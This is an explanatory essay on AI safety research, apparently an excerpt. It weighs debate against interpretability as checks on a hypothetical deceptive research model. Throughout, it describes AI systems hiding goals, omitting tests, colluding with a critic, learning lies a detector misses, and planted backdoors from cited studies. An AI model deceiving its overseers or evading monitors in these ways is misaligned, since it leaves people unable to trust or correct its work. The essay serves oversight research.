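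Interpretability could in principle help researchers predict behavior in cases nobody has tested, which a debate about Alice's past reports couldn't do. If researchers found a mechanism that makes her choose easy questions whenever an experiment might produce dangerous knowledge, they could predict what she would do in a project that hasn't started, even if she had never had a reason to use the mechanism.

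When researchers find no such mechanism, the supervisors need to know how often the scan misses hidden aims. Suppose they start with a 10% suspicion that Alice has a hidden aim, and the scan never raises a false alarm. If it misses 5% of hidden aims, a clean result reduces the suspicion to about 0.6%. If it misses 95%, the suspicion falls only to about 9.5%. Auditing games provide miss rates for aims that researchers planted, but nobody has measured the rate for aims that arise on their own in a model like Alice, so the supervisors couldn't say how much a clean result should reassure them.

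## Substitutes or complements

The supervisors now have two imperfect checks on Alice. They could put all their effort into improving one, or use both and hope that each catches some of what the other misses. Researchers disagree about which is wiser, and some expect a capable enough Alice to get past both.

### The case for choosing one

The supervisors want to know whether they can rely on Alice's report. If either debate or a scan of her activations could reliably settle this, the other would add little. The two research programmes also compete for researchers and compute. On this view they are substitutes, and it makes sense to back whichever looks more promising.

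The methods overlap when Alice knows the report is false. Bob could expose the false claim, and a lie detector could show that she doesn't believe it. But if the report is false because of a software bug she hasn't noticed, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, because she believes what she wrote. Bob might still find the bug. However, a debate about the score, even if perfect, wouldn't show whether she had just written down the number they expected.

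For the same reason, perfecting one method would reduce the need for the other but not remove it. With perfect interpretability, the supervisors could see every flaw that Alice knew about and left out, but they would still need someone to find the flaws she didn't know about. A perfect debate could settle questions about Alice's own reasoning, but the debaters would have to do interpretability to get evidence about her computation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that even then, the debaters could choose among truthful arguments for their own reasons.

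The more practical argument is that the two approaches compete for resources. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that hardly anyone worked on debate for several years after Barnes's experiments, and that he regrets failing to get the work started at DeepMind. The first projects of his new organisation, Resolution, cover scalable oversight, learning theory, complexity theory and a few other areas, but not mechanistic interpretability. However, he told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't put everything into one area even if time were short, because additional computing power has strongly diminishing returns in any one area.

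Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes an improvement in the other less valuable. Two checks on the same report fit this definition even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose debate misses 10% of deceptive reports and a probe misses 50%, so 5% get past both. Halving debate's miss rate would catch another 2.5% of deceptive reports. If the probe misses only 10%, then 1% get past both, and halving debate's miss rate would catch only another 0.5%. Using both checks is still much safer than using either alone.

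For debate and interpretability to be complements in the economists' sense, one would have to make the other work better. Interpretability might improve debate by showing whether the debaters are holding back, which the judge can't tell from their arguments.

### Cost and access

A probe takes very little compute to run. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a simple probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion to produce the token. A debate takes much more compute because it requires running a critic and a judge. If Bob uses as much compute to check the report as Alice used to write it, one debate doubles the total, and the safety case by Buhl and colleagues calls for several debates on each paper.

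Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He mentioned that a company might accept a factor of 2 to 10 during a temporary pause. A company racing against others would find that much harder to accept.

Building interpretability tools can also be expensive. UK AISI's research agenda *Interpretability* lists the cost of current techniques among the reasons they might not work for future models. One of its questions is whether researchers could get similar value from sparse autoencoders for a fraction of the effort. White-box methods range from cheap probes to expensive attribution graphs, and they are cheap only for the simplest questions.

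Debate has some advantage over probes for outside auditors, who often don't have a model's weights. Without weights or activations they can't use a probe, but they could still ask another model to criticise Alice's answers and have a judge read the exchange. They couldn't train Alice by debate, however, because that also requires control of the weights. A company could run the probe and send the auditors its readings, but the auditors would then have to trust the company.

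A team at UK AISI studies how much access an evaluator needs to catch particular problems. Irving said the team does much of this work on open models, where researchers can try anything, and that the institute uses the results in talks with companies. The companies sometimes grant more access afterwards. Cooperation is voluntary, and he declined to say what access the institute has.

### The case for using both

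Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that high confidence probably requires debate or amplification plus "some white box component". Candidates for that component include mechanistic interpretability, developmental interpretability (which studies how a model's structure forms during training), and approaches inspired by physics. He added that none of these bets has fully paid off and that nobody quite knows how the white box component would interact with debate or amplification. His remark supports looking inside the model in some way, but it doesn't endorse today's tools.

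*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for tools that examine a model's internals. If a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its text may contain no evidence for a monitor to find. FAR.AI's researchers trained a model to slip the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics, and it convincingly denied having any hidden goal. They also trained a model that monitored safety accurately on nearly all transcripts but approved its own dangerous answers about biological weapons, which it recognised as its own without a label.

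Two debaters running on the same model could fail in this way, but a simple probe can't collude because it has no goals. The researchers built both models to misbehave, so the results show only that such failures are possible. FAR.AI concedes that a language model's broad knowledge may help it handle unfamiliar cases better than a small probe, and recommends keeping black-box monitoring as well.

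Nanda reached a similar position from his doubts about reliability. He wants a portfolio of imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, that makes deception harder and riskier for a model. For the first very powerful systems, he thought monitoring written reasoning was an easier way to improve safety than interpretability. If many capable AI systems become available to do research, he would put scalable oversight that uses them ahead of interpretability. His ranking carries some weight because interpretability is his own field.

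OpenAI planned in 2023 to combine the two. Its Superalignment team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to help align more capable systems. One researcher on the project expected it to rely heavily on scalable oversight for precise training signals. Other core parts of the plan were automated interpretability, adversarial testing and easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a model on problems people can check in the hope that it behaves as well on harder ones. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so the team never tested the whole plan.

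The mixture of methods remained in use after the team ended. In mid-2026, Irving guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all relying on some scalable oversight, some training for good character, and a lot of monitoring, both white-box and black-box. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will.

### What a second check adds

How much the supervisors gain from a second check depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose debate and a scan each miss a fraction $p$ of deceptive reports, and the correlation between their misses is $r$. Then

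$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and independent errors ($r = 0$), 1% of deceptive reports get past both checks, so adding the scan to debate cuts the misses by a factor of ten. If $r$ is 0.5, the share rises to $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%. The scan then misses 55% of the deceptive reports that debate misses, so adding it cuts the misses by less than half.

A second check can also add false alarms. Suppose Alice writes 1,000 reports, ten of them deceptive, and each check wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The supervisors could investigate a report if either check flags it or only if both do. The table shows the expected numbers under each rule, assuming the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

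| When the supervisors investigate | Correlation | Deceptive reports flagged | Honest reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| If either check flags the report | 0 | 9.90 | 97 |
| If either check flags the report | 0.5 | 9.45 | 73 |
| Only if both checks flag it | 0 | 8.10 | 2 |
| Only if both checks flag it | 0.5 | 8.55 | 26 |

A single check would flag nine of the ten deceptive reports and about 50 honest ones. If two checks make independent errors, investigating every report that either one flags catches nearly all the deception but almost doubles the number of honest reports that people have to investigate. Investigating only the reports that both flag avoids nearly all the honest ones, but misses 19% of the deceptive reports, compared with 10% for a single check.

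The cheapest way to combine the methods misses more deception than debate alone. The company would run the probe on all 1,000 reports and hold debates only on the 59 or so that the probe flags, so it would investigate a report only if both methods flag it. To get the 1% figure, the company has to investigate every report that the probe flags and also pay for debates on the other 941.

### Why the misses might coincide

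Debate and interpretability both rely on what the models know. If Alice doesn't know that her result is wrong, a lie detector has no lie to detect, and Bob, a copy of the same model, probably doesn't know that either. An obfuscated argument can therefore get past both checks. Using a different model as the critic may help. Irving mentioned a theorist who gets the best results by having one model write proofs and another check them, because a model checks its own proofs less strictly.

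People's blind spots could also affect both methods. If people don't recognise a kind of deception, they won't label examples of it for the probe, and they will train a simulated judge to accept it.

Other failures of one method need not affect the other. If Bob keeps quiet because he shares Alice's aim, his silence doesn't change her activations. If her report is literally true but misleading, a lie detector may find nothing, while an honest critic could still point out what she left out. These cases give some reason to expect the correlation between failures of debate and interpretability to be well below 1, but nobody has measured it.

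The correlation between the methods' failures can also grow over time. Irving explained that safety methods don't start out failing in the same cases. Developers find bad behaviour and train it away, which leaves the behaviour that none of their methods caught.

Suppose a model has 1,000 bad habits, and debate and a scan each miss 10% of them independently. Together they find 990. If training removes exactly those, both checks miss the ten that remain. When the company tests the new model, neither check finds a problem, and the supervisors may take this as two independent signs of safety. Real training might miss some of the known habits and create new ones, but a check still gives stronger evidence if the developers haven't already used it to decide what to fix.

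### Lie detectors in the training signal

A company may be tempted to train on a detector's findings anyway, because human judgements are expensive. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They imagined cheap reviewers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and careful reviewers who recognise lies but cost more. The careful reviewers label 5% of the examples, and a probe is trained on those labels. The cheap reviewers label the rest, except when the probe detects a lie and a careful reviewer takes over.

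Cundy and Gleave assembled about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this, and the deceptive one says that everything worked normally. Instead of the reviewers, Cundy and Gleave used a simple rule that scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

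If the detector caught a fraction $t$ of lies at random, the average reward for lying would be

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

This is more than the truth earns only if $t$ is below one third, but in the experiment, honesty required a much better detector than that. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by having it try several answers and reinforcing the better ones. The model lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of the lies in the dataset. It had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed, so the detector's average performance mattered little.

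With a detector that caught 95% of the lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. Honesty also depended on a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the trained model $\pi$ differs from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

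The training method also made a large difference. When the model learned from the fixed pairs of answers instead of trying out its own, it had fewer chances to discover which lies would succeed, and it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies.

Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training without exploration, and a strong penalty for departing from an honest model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. Companies may find this advice difficult to follow, since they increasingly use weak penalties when they train reasoning models. The effect of scale is unclear because detectors tend to become more accurate on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. The study used simulated reviewers and a single dataset,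 and it counted only direct contradictions of facts in the conversation as lies, which would exclude Alice's selective testing.

The advice about exploration conflicts with debate training, because debaters who don't explore widely may never find the best arguments or may deliberately avoid them. If a company added a lie detector's readings to the debate reward, Alice could learn to evade the detector through the same exploration. Unless the detector is very accurate, it would probably be more useful as a separate check on the debaters than as part of their reward.

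FAR.AI is more optimistic about ordinary training, where the reward doesn't depend on a detector. It argues that models need their existing internal representations to perform well, so hiding information from a probe should be harder than producing text that satisfies a monitor. Cundy and Gleave's result doesn't refute this, because their reward favoured lies that the detector missed.

### Questions that expose an omission

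A probe could also make questioning more effective without further training. UK AISI lists combining activation monitoring with deliberate interrogation among the problems on which it knows of no earlier work. The interrogator's question would make the model address a particular claim, and the probe might detect a lie even if the model's answer is convincing.

This could help with the deletion report, where Alice states the score truthfully but deceives by omission. The supervisors could ask, "Did you leave out any test that might change our conclusion?" If she answers no, she tells a lie that a detector might recognise.

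FAR.AI suggests going further and writing the model's answer for it. Supervisors would put the word "no" in Alice's reply, so she couldn't avoid the question, and then check her activations for signs of lying. It is still unknown whether lie detectors work on answers the model didn't choose. The method would fail if Alice chose easy questions out of habit, without representing the choice as misleading.

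### Debates about a model's own weights

A more ambitious design would give Bob access to Alice's weights and activations and let him cite them as evidence. He might claim that a feature for "easy questions" was active while she designed her test, and that suppressing it would make her choose harder questions. The judge could have someone run that experiment, and wouldn't need to understand the rest of the network.

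Researchers have argued on AI safety forums about whether debate would add anything to interpretability tools alone. Supporters say that it rewards debaters for building better tools, since tools that help expose an opponent help a debater win, so developers wouldn't have to invent every tool themselves. One supporter thinks it plausible that people could train an AI to use such tools to show that another AI is being deceptive, as long as they get the training right and keep the two AIs from cooperating.

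Opponents reply that keeping the debaters from cooperating is essentially the whole problem. Access to Alice's weights lets Bob expose her but doesn't give him a reason to. If he shares her aim, he can ignore an incriminating feature just as he could ignore an incriminating line of code. The proposal assumes that developers can make a model try its hardest to reveal deception, and if they could do that reliably, they would have solved much of the original problem. Opponents also doubt that anyone can define deception completely, and a debater trained to find it might miss whatever the definition leaves out.

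The objection is strong if debate over weights is meant to be a guarantee. But training could still favour the supporters' side, because Bob could keep Alice's secret only by exploration hacking. The design might work well until models learn to hold back in this way, and be least reliable after that.

Debate might also help people check interpretability claims. Suppose one model labels a feature in Alice "a score copied from the logs". A critic searches for a passage where the feature is active but there are no logs, and the judge reads it. One clear counterexample would be enough to reject the label. Debate suits this task because judges in earlier experiments did best when a critic could give them something specific to check. Both designs are still mostly proposals, so it is unclear how well they would work.

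The need for such checks will grow as AI models take over more interpretability work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) rates scalability as high for models that explain their own internals, moderate for automated analysis and low for the ambitious approach. But it warns that models may give self-serving explanations, which need independent validation, and that automated analysis still needs people to catch systematic errors. An activation oracle that explains Alice's activations raises the same concern, especially if it is built from a copy of Alice. People would struggle to check its explanations too, so interpretability at this scale would itself need scalable oversight.

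### Those who expect neither to be enough

Some researchers think combining the two methods doesn't remove the main difficulty. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that behave well during evaluation but might behave differently elsewhere. Oversight based on behaviour can make a model more reliable in the situations that training and testing cover, but it can't distinguish a model that is aligned everywhere from one that behaves well only in those situations.

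Interpretability could in principle distinguish lasting alignment from a shallow rule or a habit limited to tests, but researchers would have to show that an internal feature corresponds to lasting alignment. The problem is partly circular. If researchers call a feature "honesty" because it is active when a model answers honestly in tests, they still don't know what it does outside tests.

Irving shares much of this pessimism but also argues for combining methods. He doubts that current techniques can deliver many "nines" of reliability (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three). He thinks monitoring, honesty training and white-box detectors could all fail for the same reason. He says developers using current methods wouldn't be confident that their plan would work until it already had.

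He also thinks a method could fail suddenly. As a student, he wrote a program to play a board game and kept beating it as he let it look further ahead. After he added a couple more turns, it beat him every time. A judge might lose the ability to follow debaters just as quickly, in which case the miss rates measured on today's models would be a poor guide to those of their successors. He doesn't claim that this will happen, and he thinks people who are sure that ordinary methods will fail are overconfident.

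A sceptic in the forum discussions made the related complaint that there will be plenty of debate protocols but few principled arguments about when they are safe to use. The sceptic would rather have new researchers study the foundations that could let them predict when debate will fail, and expects such work to move beyond the details of debate fairly quickly.

Supporters answered that a method only has to work long enough for AI systems to help align their successors, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped, not for arbitrarily capable models. A method that lets people safely use somewhat more capable models would then be valuable even if it eventually failed. The sceptic accepted that goal but pointed out that people who don't know when debate will fail also don't know when to stop relying on it.

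They also disagreed about what the AI helpers could do. The sceptic thought a safe model could plausibly take over much routine work, but doubted that it could produce major alignment breakthroughs. People would have to judge those ideas, and their errors might compound as a debate goes deeper. The supporters' plan depends on that kind of research. Debate has so far worked best on programs and puzzles, which gives little evidence of whether it can support such work.

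Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be deceptive without anyone detecting it, so they limit what it can do, for example by isolating it and restricting its permissions. In Alice's case, the company could refuse to adopt her deletion method until people had repeated the work, which would take the week or two that she was supposed to save. FAR.AI regards control as a final layer of defence and doesn't think current versions can give high confidence either. Irving thinks that strict isolation would greatly reduce the risk, though probably not to zero, and that the world isn't on track to take it that seriously.

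When 80,000 Hours asked him when developers should slow down, he said "now". He also hopes that some combination of methods will work, and currently favours scalable oversight together with a better understanding of how models learn and the personas they adopt. A slowdown would give researchers time to find out whether these methods work together, and would make it easier for companies to use a method that costs several times as much.
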